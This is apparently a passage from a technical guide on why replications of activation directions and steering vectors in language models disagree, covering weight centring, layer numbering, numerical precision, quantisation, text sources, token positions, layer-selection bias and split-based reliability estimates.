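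Centring the weights that write to the residual stream changes the stream's activations but leaves the model's predictions the same. It adjusts these weights so that the entries of every vector added to the stream sum to zero, which removes each activation's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). LayerNorm would subtract that component anyway before the next layer reads the stream. This centring uses the mean over the entries of one vector, not the mean over many texts.

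Suppose two vectors each have 20% of their squared length along the all-ones direction, with the same sign, and their remaining components are at right angles to each other. Their cosine is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 before centring and 0 after.

The default changed in April 2026, when *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) introduced TransformerBridge, a loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for processing. The old loader still works and still processes them. Someone who updates only the loading line of an old notebook may therefore get 0.2 where the notebook used to give 0. The old names for positions in the model also still work, so the change doesn't trigger an error. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing, but it alters the weights in place, so the user must reload the model to recover the originals.

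Centring leaves predictions unchanged only in models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2 and Pythia. Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without subtracting its mean, so centring would change their predictions. For LayerNorm models, a replicator can test whether centring explains a discrepancy without rerunning the model, by subtracting the mean of each computed direction's entries from that direction and recomputing the cosine.

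The old defaults also centre the unembedding matrix and fold the final normalisation into it. Both steps change the cosines between unembedding vectors, but whitening the vectors, as Park and colleagues did, cancels these effects.

### Which layer is layer 20?

Transformers returns activations in a list called `hidden_states`. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the list has one entry for the embeddings and one for each layer, or block. If the code numbers blocks from zero, the output of block i is `hidden_states[i+1]`. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks, so its list has 33 entries. "Layer 20" could mean `hidden_states[20]`, the output of block 19, or `hidden_states[21]`, the output of block 20.

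An off-by-one error in layer numbering is easy to miss because neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the cosine between mismatched layers looks plausible. Comparing every layer on one side with every layer on the other exposes the error. If only the numbering differs, layer 20 on one side will, for example, match layer 21 on the other to within rounding error.

The last entry needs a separate check. In the Transformers code for Qwen2 and Llama, it holds the last block's output after the final normalisation, while the entries for earlier blocks hold the raw residual stream, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes. TransformerLens's guide makes no exception for the last block, so anyone who follows its list on these models will find a divergence even though neither program has a bug. Recording the last block's output directly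 and comparing it with the last entry shows whether normalisation is the cause. The behaviour varies between models and could change between versions, so any record of a replication should include the version number. The check on Qwen2 and Llama used version 5.19.0.

### When precision matters

Rounding a number to bf16 changes it by at most 0.39%, but the errors build up across layers. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, ran Gemma-4-12B in bf16 and fp32 and found that the median per-token difference in activations was 0.3% to 1.3%, depending on the layer.

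A small error hardly changes the direction of a single activation. An error of 1% at right angles to the vector leaves a cosine of 1/√(1 + 0.01²) = 0.99995 with the exact value. A difference in means is more sensitive because the subtraction removes most of the length but can leave the error. Suppose both means have length 1, each has an independent error of 0.01, and their difference has length 0.05. The two errors combine to √2 × 0.01 = 0.014, which is 0.28 of the difference. The cosine with the exact direction is then 1/√(1 + 0.28²), or about 0.96.

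This example is pessimistic because Lee's 1% applies to individual tokens, and averaging reduces the random part of the error. With 100 texts per set and one token from each, a 1% error falls to 0.1% and the cosine in the example rises to 0.9996. Any error common to both sets cancels in the subtraction. Using bf16 should therefore rarely change a difference-in-means vector much, unless the concept is weak and the texts are few.

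The cancellation can fail badly, as it does in Pythia-70M. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that the model's scores for possible next tokens share an offset of around 1,000, while the top two scores typically differ by 0.73. Near 1,000, bf16 can represent only every eighth whole number, so rounding loses the ranking of the scores. The model's average loss on test text rose from 4.55 in fp32 to 6.68 in bf16, but was 4.56 with bf16 weights and fp32 arithmetic.

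A hand-written running sum for averaging over thousands of tokens should use fp32 or fp64, even if the model runs in bf16. If you repeatedly add 1 in bf16, the total stops increasing at 256 because the next number the format can represent is 258.

Directions that come from gradients are much more sensitive to numerical precision. Lee traced gradients backwards through Gemma-4-12B on prompts with images. The median cosine similarity between the bf16 and fp32 gradients was 0.96 at layer 21, but fell to 0.6 at layer 19 and 0.2 at layer 17. The activations differed by only about 1%. Adding relative noise of one part in a million to the fp32 activations left the gradient almost unchanged, which supports treating fp32 as the reference.

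### Quantised weights

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4, to save memory. It changes the weights, so the errors are larger and less random than those from bf16. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) extracted steering vectors for sentiment and response length from the same pairs of texts at each precision. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the cosine similarity with the 16-bit vector was 0.989 to 0.998 for 8-bit weights and 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4, a common 4-bit format.

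Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, found that NF4 moved the mean activations for toxic and non-toxic comments by 7–11% of their length, and the difference-in-means vector by about 11–13% of its length, in two models of about 2 billion parameters. If the errors in the two means had been independent, the difference would have moved by 10–16% of the length of an activation. A difference-in-means vector is usually much shorter than an activation, so that would usually be much more than 11–13% of the vector's length. Most of the quantisation error is therefore probably common to both sets of comments and cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other.

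*Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) also found a systematic shift. Linear classifiers could identify from the activations, almost perfectly in most layers, whether a model had 16-, 8- or 4-bit weights, even after all the activations were scaled to the same length. A consistent shift cancels only if both sets of texts go through the same version of the model. A direction computed from neutral activations in a 16-bit run and trait activations in a 4-bit run will partly represent the quantisation.

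A cosine between precisions also needs comparing with the direction's split-half cosine at a single precision. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* extracted a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 89 prompts per class. Its cosine with the full-precision direction was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits. Within the 4-bit model, the split-half cosine averaged 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The 4-bit result is three standard deviations below that average, so the direction probably rotated. The comparison is conservative, because the same prompts were used at both precisions, which therefore shared most of their sampling noise.

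Such rotations are too small to explain most large gaps. If quantisation tilted two directions independently, each by the lowest cosine that Bhandari and Wade found (0.945), a true cosine of 0.60 between them would fall to about 0.54 (0.60 × 0.945²). Quantisation alone is therefore unlikely to explain a replication that gives 0.30 when the published figure is 0.60.

### Batches, hardware and inference engines

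Even the same code at the same precision can give different activations on different runs, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order in which numbers are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of summing 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, while adding either of them to 1 first gives exactly 1, because each is too small on its own to change the rounded result.

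The order of additions depends on the kernel, the low-level routine that carries out an operation on the GPU. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises work by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines, who argue that kernels often give consistent results for inputs of a fixed shape but may add in a different order when the batch size (the number of texts the model processes together) changes. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the model, so the same request can give slightly different results at different times. Horace He's team released kernels whose results do not depend on the batch, and according to Willison (2025) these kernels make Qwen3-8B fully deterministic.

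A replicator can measure the effect of batching by running one text alone and again in a batch with texts of different lengths. In fp32, the two results should agree to within rounding error. If they do not, the padding added to the shorter texts is probably affecting the computation.

Rounding errors matter far more when the model generates text. If the two most likely next tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can swap them, and everything after that point may differ. Yuan and colleagues tested four models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, with the models always choosing the most likely token. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations in bf16, and zero in fp32. The length of its answer to a given question had a standard deviation of about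 9,000 tokens, compared with about 200 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length.

Regenerating the responses for a persona vector will therefore often give different texts, even at temperature zero and with the original seed. The difference between the original and replicated vectors then includes sampling noise as well as rounding error. Reusing the original saved responses, ideally as token IDs, avoids the sampling noise.

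Many studies generate text with one program and read activations with another. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) generates text with vLLM, an inference engine built for speed, then passes the finished text through the model once to record the activations. This works because each token attends only to earlier ones, so later tokens don't change its activations. But the match is not exact. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found small but statistically significant differences between the token probabilities from vLLM and Transformers.

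Recording activations inside vLLM avoids the second pass but risks matching activations to the wrong tokens. vLLM mixes tokens from many requests in a single pass and may split a long prompt across several passes. *Undercurrent* (2026) therefore includes a component that identifies which request and position each row of activations belongs to. A mistake in that mapping causes an error far larger than any rounding error.

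Rounding can have unusually large effects in two types of model. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that a small error can change which ones the model picks. Hybrid models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry a state from token to token. During generation they round that state after every token, so errors can accumulate over a long answer. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) cites a result for Qwen3.5-9B in which storing the state in bf16 cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 87.9% to 72.1%, and notes that vLLM has since changed its default to fp32. A single pass over the finished text may not reproduce the activations that a hybrid model had while generating it.

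## Choosing texts, token positions and layers

Two programs that compute identical activations for the same input can still produce different directions if they use different texts, token positions or layers. These choices can change a cosine similarity much more than rounding or quantisation does.

### Who writes the texts

Many recipes use a language model to write the contrasting texts. Eldagla and colleagues tested how much the choice of model matters by giving two models identical prompts to write contrasting texts for six concepts. They then passed both sets of texts through the same reward model and computed a difference-in-means vector and its split-half cosine for each concept and writing model.

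| Concept | Cosine between writers | Split-half cosine, each writer | Ceiling set by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850, 0.945 | 0.94 |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.972, 0.952 | 0.98 |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.971, 0.942 | 0.98 |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956, 0.986 | 0.99 |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.990, 0.981 | 0.99 |
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961, 0.981 | 0.99 |
| Mean | 0.667 | about 0.95 | 0.98 |

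The last column is the noise ceiling calculated from the split-half cosines. Every cosine between different writers' directions falls below it, and far below it for repetition, so noise alone does not explain the disagreement. More texts from each writer would make each direction more precise but would not make the two directions more similar. This problem does not show up in split-half agreement because both halves contain the same writer's habits.

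The two repetition vectors point in partly opposite directions, although both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. The writers may have varied something else along with repetition, such as length.

Eldagla and colleagues had used vectors of this kind, from texts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, to interpret a "population direction", which represents the preferences that all users share. The direction itself was stable across seeds, but its cosines with the concepts that beat chance were only 0.03 to 0.08 in size. To see what a new writer could do to such a cosine, take two writers' unit vectors a and a′ with a cosine of 0.667. Then a′ = 0.667a + 0.745u, where u is a unit vector at right angles to a. For any direction p,

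cos(p, a′) = 0.667 × cos(p, a) + 0.745 × cos(p, u)

If p has a cosine of 0.06 with a, the first term is 0.04. A cosine of 0.05 between p and u would add or subtract another 0.04, enough to double the result or cancel it. With the second writer's vectors, the ranking of the concepts stayed the same, but diversity fell below the chance threshold. For repetition, even the sign of the alignment is uncertain. The small alignments therefore apply only to one writer's version of each concept.

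Eldagla and colleagues recommend either naming the writer or averaging vectors over several writers. If any two writers' vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.667, the average over four writers should have a cosine of about 0.89 with the average over four others. This estimate is rough because the experiment covered only two writers and six concepts.

In the persona-vector recipe, the model under study writes both sets of responses, and *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) keeps this requirement. In *VSPO* (2026), a small model writes a first response and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites it towards each pole. Both methods are balanced because the same model writes the final text for both sides. If the studied model writes one side and an outside model writes the other, the direction will partly represent the difference between the two writers.

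The extracted direction also depends on the kind of text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted separate evil vectors from descriptions of a character, dialogues and stories. The cosine between any two of these vectors was below 0.5 in both OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. Replacing the judge that filters the responses had far less effect, with cosines of at least 0.93 between the two judges' vectors for all four traits studied. Noise may explain part of the difference between text types, because only 14% of the dialogue pairs passed the filter, compared with 72% of the description pairs. Steering with any of the three vectors still made the model more evil, so a successful steering test does not show that a replicator has recovered the original direction.

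A classifier that uses only word counts can show how much of a contrast comes from vocabulary. Gangloff told the model writing the texts not to name the mathematical concept in each one, but the name still appeared in 38% of them. Word statistics separated the concepts with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for the concept vectors.

### Chat templates and system prompts

Errors in applying the chat template can make the two sets of texts differ in ways unrelated to the concept. The bug in the released LoRe code was one such error. The preprocessing stored each preferred response as a string and each rejected response as a list. The template therefore printed the rejected responses with brackets, quotation marks and commas, and this punctuation alone was enough to identify the preferred response.

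Accuracy on held-out pairs was about 0.98, but it fell to about 0.59 when Eldagla and colleagues formatted both sides identically. Testing on held-out pairs hadn't revealed the bug because those pairs had the same formatting flaw. Two other signs were that the accuracy was implausibly high for predicting personal preferences and that all the learned directions had collapsed into one. The researchers would have seen the bug if they had printed one complete formatted text from each side.

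Many chat templates have an option that adds the marker opening the assistant's turn. The last prompt token belongs to that marker when the option is on and to the end of the user's turn when it is off, so two people who both take activations at "the last prompt token" may be using different tokens. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by reporting that the option is on, that the code uses the tokenizer's own template, and that the trait instruction goes in a system message before the question.

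Code that records activations for an evil vector can include or omit the system prompt that instructed the model to be evil. If the prompt is included, every response token can attend to it, and the vector will partly represent the prompt's presence. Omitting it may still leave a system message in the input, because some chat templates, including Qwen2.5's, insert a default when none is given.

Base models have not been trained as assistants, so they need a different text format. Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the system prompt with a description of a character called Alex and turned each question into a situation for Alex to face. The cosine similarity between a base model's vector from such texts and a chat model's vector from ordinary conversations would reflect the difference in format as well as the difference between the models.

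### The first token and padding

The extremely large activations that can inflate cosines usually occur at the first token of a text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) examined the beginning-of-sequence token, which many tokenizers put before the text. In six models, the length of its activation vector rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reported that one coordinate of the first token's activation reached 17,536 in Pythia-410M.

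These values persist through most of the network. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that the fourth and fifth of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers add them and the last two remove them. Layer 20, the usual choice for persona vectors in that model, is well within the range where they persist.

Suppose ordinary activations have norm 1 and the first token's activation has norm 100. The first token then contributes 100/50 = 2.0 units along its own direction to an average over 50 tokens, and 100/40 = 2.5 units to an average over 40. If the trait texts have 40 tokens and the neutral texts have 50, their difference in means contains 0.5 units along that direction that come only from the difference in text length.

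If the real difference between the two sets has length 0.1 and is perpendicular to the first token's direction, the estimated vector has a cosine of 0.1/√(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.20 with the real one. Two unrelated traits would appear almost identical, with a cosine of 0.25/0.26 = 0.96, if both had shorter texts than the neutral set. If one had shorter texts and the other had longer ones, the cosine could be −0.96.

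Leaving out the first token helps, but adding more data does not, because the first token's large activation is nearly the same in every text. An average over only the response already excludes this token, since it belongs to the prompt. If dropping the first token from each text changes a direction drastically, that token was probably dominating it.

However, the large activation is not always at the first position. According to *House of Cards* (2024), it occurs in Mistral-7B at the beginning-of-sequence token if the text has one, and otherwise at the first full stop. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding this token did not move the large activations in two Llama 2 models but moved some of them in Mixtral-8x7B. Printing the length of the activation vector at each position shows which tokens to exclude.

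A replicator can't assume that the tokenizer adds the beginning-of-sequence token, because open models follow no consistent practice, as *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes. The token can also be added twice, once in the chat template and again when the tokenizer processes the formatted string. The list of token IDs then begins with the same number twice.

Padding can also shift positions, and code may add it to the left or right of shorter texts. With right padding, the last position holds a padding token for every text shorter than the longest in the batch, so code that reads the last position mostly records activations at padding tokens. The resulting direction changes with the batch size, and the error disappears when the code processes one text at a time.

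Left padding puts every text's last real token in the last position, but it moves the first real token of shorter texts away from position zero. Code that drops position zero then removes a padding token from those texts and leaves the first real token's enormous activation in the average. The code needs to exclude padding on either side before dropping any other token.

### Last token or average

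The last token can attend to everything before it, while an average gives every token equal weight. Which works better depends on the concept. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared these two methods and max pooling, which takes the largest value in each dimension. The last token was best for detecting environmental content, and max pooling was best for social and governance content. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averages worked better for steering between languages, and suggests that this is because the last token is often punctuation with little information about the language. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that an average across generated tokens agreed with reference embeddings better than any single token did.

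Reading activations at different token positions can produce very different vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* trained steering vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat on the same datasets with seven prompt formats. Some formats contained the answer, such as "A", and the code read the activation at that token. Others stopped just before the answer. Cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The thesis attributes the low cosines between the two groups to position, since producing an answer requires a different computation from producing the token after it. But cosines were as low as 0.25 even among the formats that contained the answer, so the prompt's wording must also matter.

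No format gave clearly better steering than the others. However, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) found a very large gap in steering performance between token choices across 512 concepts. The effect of token position on steering evidently depends on the method used.

Researchers can also estimate a direction at one token position and apply it at another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) estimated directions at the last token, then applied them to every token in a text and took the maximum as the text's score. In every case, this performed worse than scoring only the last token. The paper notes that other tokens may still be informative, because it never estimated a direction from all the tokens.

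Gangloff shows how much these choices matter together. The task was to tell which mathematical objects belong to a structure, for instance whether the integers form an abelian group. Two kinds of concept vector were compared, both computed as differences in means in the same 32-billion-parameter model. Ordinary vectors, extracted from general texts at the last token, had an AUC of 0.44 to 0.52 on questions about the objects, which is no better than guessing. Vectors extracted from questions of that kind, at the object's name, reached 0.82 to 0.89 on objects left out of the extraction. The two methods also subtract different references, so the comparison does not show whether the texts, the position or the reference raised the AUC.

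### How directions change with depth

The cosine similarity between two models' vectors can depend heavily on the layer. *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, an early study, extracted vectors for sycophancy, power-seeking and other behaviours from Llama 2 7B and its chat version. The similarity was near 1 in the first layers, then fell, and for some behaviours rose again to about 0.9 around layer 11. Two people who measured a few layers apart could have drawn opposite conclusions about whether chat training had changed how the model represents a behaviour.

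*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracks difference-in-means directions through the layers in which a model comes to separate a concept from its opposite. For the same concept in the same model, the directions at the first and last of these layers had a mean cosine similarity of 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees.

Relations between concepts can be much more stable. In Gangloff's study, the similarities between concept vectors barely changed from about a quarter of the way through the network to the second-to-last layer, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers. Both results can hold because rotating all the directions together leaves the cosines between them unchanged. Measuring both directions at layer 18 instead of layer 20 may therefore have little effect, but comparing one from layer 18 with another from layer 20 can make related concepts look unrelated.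 Even when the correlation between layers is high, the cosines could differ from layer to layer because they can all rise or fall together.

Published comparisons sometimes mix layers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) chose a layer separately for each steering vector before comparing them. The vector trained on the BBH reasoning tasks came from layer 3 and aligned with none of the others, yet it still changed behaviour on MMLU, a different benchmark. A replicator who finds a low cosine between vectors from different layers should recompute both at a common layer before concluding that they represent different things.

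### Why the best layer gives an inflated figure

Researchers often try several layers and report the best one. Suppose the true value is 0.50 at each of eight layers and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The largest of the eight errors averages 1.42 standard deviations, so the best layer's measured value will average about 0.54. A replicator who uses that layer with fresh data will get 0.50 on average, even if both sides did everything else correctly. This upward bias is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers share much of their noise, but it grows if researchers also try several prompts and token positions.

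Selection bias mainly affects the quantity used to make the selection. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) chose the layer where steering produced the strongest trait expression while the text remained coherent. This can inflate the measured steering effect at that layer, but it inflates a cosine measured there only if the errors in the two measurements are correlated.

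*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the bias from choosing the layer on the test data instead of separate validation data. It studied models of brain recordings, but the statistical problem is the same. The bias raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output layer only because of this bias, while in 11 others the advantage was real.

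*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a study of models that correct themselves while being steered, tested Gemma-2-27B at layers 22 and 34. It reports results for layer 22 because self-correction was more common there. For Llama-3.3-70B, the paper acknowledges that choosing a layer after seeing favourable results could introduce bias, although the layer was chosen before the main experiments.

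*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing the layer through cross-validation on the training data alone. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose their layer in advance, based on earlier work. A replicator should measure at the published layer first, then plot the results for all layers. If the published value appears one layer away, the two studies may number layers differently. If the whole curve lies slightly below the published value, a plausible explanation is that the original study selected its best-scoring layer.

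### What a methods section should state

| Choice | Details needed |
|---|---|
| Texts | Writer model and version, full prompts, sampling settings, filter and share of texts that passed |
| Template and system prompt | Template version, whether it opens the assistant's turn, any default system message, and whether the trait instruction was present when recording activations |
| First token | Whether each text begins with a beginning-of-sequence token, and which positions the average excludes |
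| Padding | Side, batch size and how the code excludes padding |
| Token position | Which tokens the direction comes from, and which tokens it is later applied to |
| Layer | Number and counting convention, all layers tried, and the data and measure used to choose |

Publishing the token IDs and a mask of the averaged positions would let a replicator reproduce everything in this table except the layer.

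## Repeatability of a direction within one model

Even when the model, recipe and layer stay fixed, a new fitting seed or a new sample of texts can give a different direction. A replicator can measure each effect separately by changing only the seed or only the texts. The results show how much of a gap with a published figure these two sources of variation could explain.

### Three tests of one direction

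Eldagla and colleagues ran three such tests on their population direction for shared preferences. They fitted it to the choices of 941 people in Community Alignment, a public data set in which people pick the best of several responses.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Mean cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fitting seeds, 1,500 iterations | Starting weights | All the data | 0.82 (0.68 to 0.97) |
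| Ten fitting seeds, 10,000 iterations | Starting weights | All the data | 0.9999 (0.9997 to 1.0000) |
| Five splits, 10,000 iterations | Which data go into training | Starting weights, much of the training data | 0.865 (0.860 to 0.871) |
| Disjoint halves | The people and all their choices | Model and recipe | 0.372 |

The seed test shows whether the optimiser reaches the same direction from the same data, while the split test shows how far the direction moves when part of the data changes. Fitting on disjoint halves comes closest to a second lab collecting its own data, although each fit uses only half as much data.

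The size of the error bars depends heavily on whether the seed or the split is varied. The population direction's cosine with the pretrained reward head, the vector that the original reward model uses to score responses, was 0.0301 ± 0.0001 across seeds and 0.0276 ± 0.0070 across splits. The averages differ by only about a third of the split spread but by 25 times the seed spread, so a replicator who knew only the seed spread would wrongly treat the difference as real.

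### Unfinished fitting can look like a seed effect

With enough iterations, all ten runs, each with a different seed, converged to practically the same direction. At 1,500 iterations they seemed to have reached several distinct solutions, but the training loss was still falling.

Gradient descent, the basic method for fitting weights, explains how this can happen. Near the best solution, each step removes a fixed fraction k of the remaining error along each axis, so after t steps the share left is

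(1 − k)ᵗ

The fraction k is larger along axes where the data vary more. With k = 0.01, almost none of the starting error is left after 1,500 steps. With k = 0.00045, about 51% is left after 1,500 steps and 1.1% after 10,000. The remaining error comes from the random starting weights, so it differs between seeds.

A single slow axis is enough to produce both cosines in the table, though the real optimiser may behave differently. If the squared length of the leftover part is 0.22 times that of the solution, the expected cosine between the directions from two seeds is 1/1.22 = 0.82. By 10,000 steps the leftover part is 46 times shorter, which raises the expected cosine to 0.9999.

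Test accuracy can level off long before the direction settles. It was 0.680 at 1,500 iterations and 0.681 at 10,000, so a rule that stops training when validation performance levels off can stop too early. A stricter rule continues training until the gradient is close to zero, its value at the best solution. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) trains its probes in 64-bit arithmetic until no entry of the gradient exceeds one millionth.

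Logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the weights' squared length to the loss, has exactly one best solution. If such a probe depends on its fitting seed, the optimizer has not converged. Methods that fit several directions together are not guaranteed a unique solution. Eldagla and colleagues' method learns a set of basis directions V and a list of weights w, and only the product Vw affects predictions. Replacing V with VR and w with R⁻¹w, for any invertible matrix R, leaves the product unchanged. The individual basis directions are therefore arbitrary, and their cosines with a concept vector could take any value, so the researchers compare only the products.

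In an example from image models, *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) reports that the overall decision boundary was reproducible across five refits, but the eight separate axes that made it up were not.

Seeds can also affect the choice of settings. In Eldagla and colleagues' tuning runs, changing the starting weights alone moved validation accuracy by about 0.03, while accuracy differed by about 0.001 between candidate settings. They therefore gave every candidate the same starting weights. Otherwise, someone replicating the work could pick a different penalty by chance and get a different direction.

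### Splits that share data

The five splits agree better than the halves partly because they share data. Eldagla and colleagues usually hold out 20% of conversation turns for validation and 20% for testing, which leaves 60% for training. Two random selections of 60% share, on average, 60% of their turns.

Let f be the share of each training set that also appears in the other. As before, S is the squared length of the true direction, N is that of the sampling error, and r = S/(S + N) is the reliability. The common data put the same error into both estimates, which adds fN to their dot product:

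expected cosine = (S + fN) / (S + N) = r + f(1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (cosine − f) / (1 − f)

For the five splits, r = (0.865 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.66. Two training sets of the same size that share no data should therefore give a cosine of about 0.66. The narrow range across splits, 0.860 to 0.871, is not evidence against this estimate, because every pair of splits has about the same overlap.

The halves need a different correction because each contains half as much data. The Spearman–Brown formula turns 0.372 into 2 × 0.372/1.372 = 0.54 for the full sample. This is still below 0.66, probably because the splits separate conversation turns but keep the same 941 people, so any peculiarity of those people appears in every split, whereas the two halves contain different people. Chance may also contribute, since the halves' cosine has a reported spread of ± 0.074, which corresponds to a reliability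 between 0.46 and 0.62. Both corrections are approximate here because they assume that a direction is a simple average over the data.

The right unit for splitting the data depends on what the result is meant to generalise to. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) splits its data by patient, so no patient appears in both halves.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) extracted emotion directions from a speech model using recordings of ten speakers. When the same speakers contributed to every direction, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from the speakers' voices. With different speakers in each half of the data, the two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, and anger had a cosine of 0.60 with surprise. At this level of noise, anger and surprise are almost indistinguishable,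 so the 0.60 is weak evidence of how far apart the underlying directions are.

A single pair of resamples can also make a vector look more repeatable than it is. *CircuitSteer*'s two redraws for sycophancy had a cosine of 0.97 with each other. In a separate test, *CircuitSteer* reports that what appear to be the same two redraws had an average cosine of only 0.77 with the vector from the original split.

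### Different vectors with similar predictions

The directions that Eldagla and colleagues obtained from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.372 but made almost the same predictions. On held-out choices from the second half, the first half's direction was right 66.97% of the time and the second half's own direction 67.17%. The two directions' scores for the held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.924.

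A direction v scores an activation x by the dot product v · x. If activations barely vary along some axis, the weight v puts on that axis barely affects how scores differ between texts. The data therefore only weakly constrain that weight, and sampling noise can change it a lot without changing the predictions much.

Suppose 37% of each vector's squared length lies in a part that both vectors share, and the other 63% lies in parts at right angles to each other. The cosine is then 0.37. If the activations have 20 times as much variance along the shared part as along the other parts, each vector's scores have a variance of 0.37 × 20 + 0.63 = 8.03, and 7.4 of that comes from the shared part. The correlation between the scores is 7.4/8.03 = 0.92. A twentyfold difference in variance would therefore be enough to explain both of Eldagla and colleagues' figures.

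Such differences are common. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that the variance in their activations from Llama-3.3-70B was concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. They compared probes with a cosine that weights each axis by its variance:

weighted cosine = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The formula gives the correlation between the two directions' scores on those data. In their experiments, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe for one kind of truthfulness worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

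*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the result to other models, layers and subjects. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variance in every setting, while the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%. The relation was weaker for difference-in-means directions, at 79%.

The weighted cosine is the better measure when the claim is that two probes detect the same thing. However, it isn't comparable with a published ordinary cosine, and it changes with the data used to compute Σ. A high value also doesn't guarantee that two vectors will steer a model alike, because steering adds the whole vector, including the parts along which activations rarely vary. In *CircuitSteer*'s tests, though, vectors that differed somewhat had similar steering effects. Vectors from new random splits had average cosines of 0.83 (toxicity)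 and 0.77 (sycophancy) with the originals. They reduced toxicity by 0.175, compared with 0.167 for the original vector, and sycophancy by 0.073, compared with 0.070.

### How many pairs a steering vector needs

Overlap also affects studies of how quickly a direction stabilises as the sample grows. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computed difference-in-means vectors at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat for 36 behaviours. For each behaviour, it built a reference vector from 500 activation pairs, then drew 25 subsets at each of several smaller sizes and measured the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most behaviours, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, and the thesis concludes that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector in most cases.

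But the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so each subset vector shares part of its error with it. Let v be the ratio of noise to signal, N/S, with 100 pairs. Taking S = 1, the subset vector has squared length 1 + v. The reference has five times as many pairs, so its squared length is 1 + v/5. One fifth of the reference's pairs are also in the subset, which adds v/5 to the dot product and makes it 1 + v/5. Therefore

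expected cosine = (1 + v/5) / √((1 + v)(1 + v/5)) = √((1 + v/5) / (1 + v))

Setting this to 0.90 gives v = 0.31. Two independent vectors from 100 pairs each would then have an expected cosine of 1/(1 + v) = 0.76. The same noise level gives the following values at other sample sizes:

| Pairs | Cosine with the 500-pair reference | Same, if there were no real direction | Cosine between two independent vectors |
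|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 150 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 250 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

A cosine of 0.76 between a vector from 100 new pairs for such a behaviour and another 100-pair vector is not a discrepancy that needs explaining. Behaviours above 0.90 in the study would give higher cosines. The thesis found that the vectors stabilised fastest for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, whose individual activation differences agreed most closely with one another.

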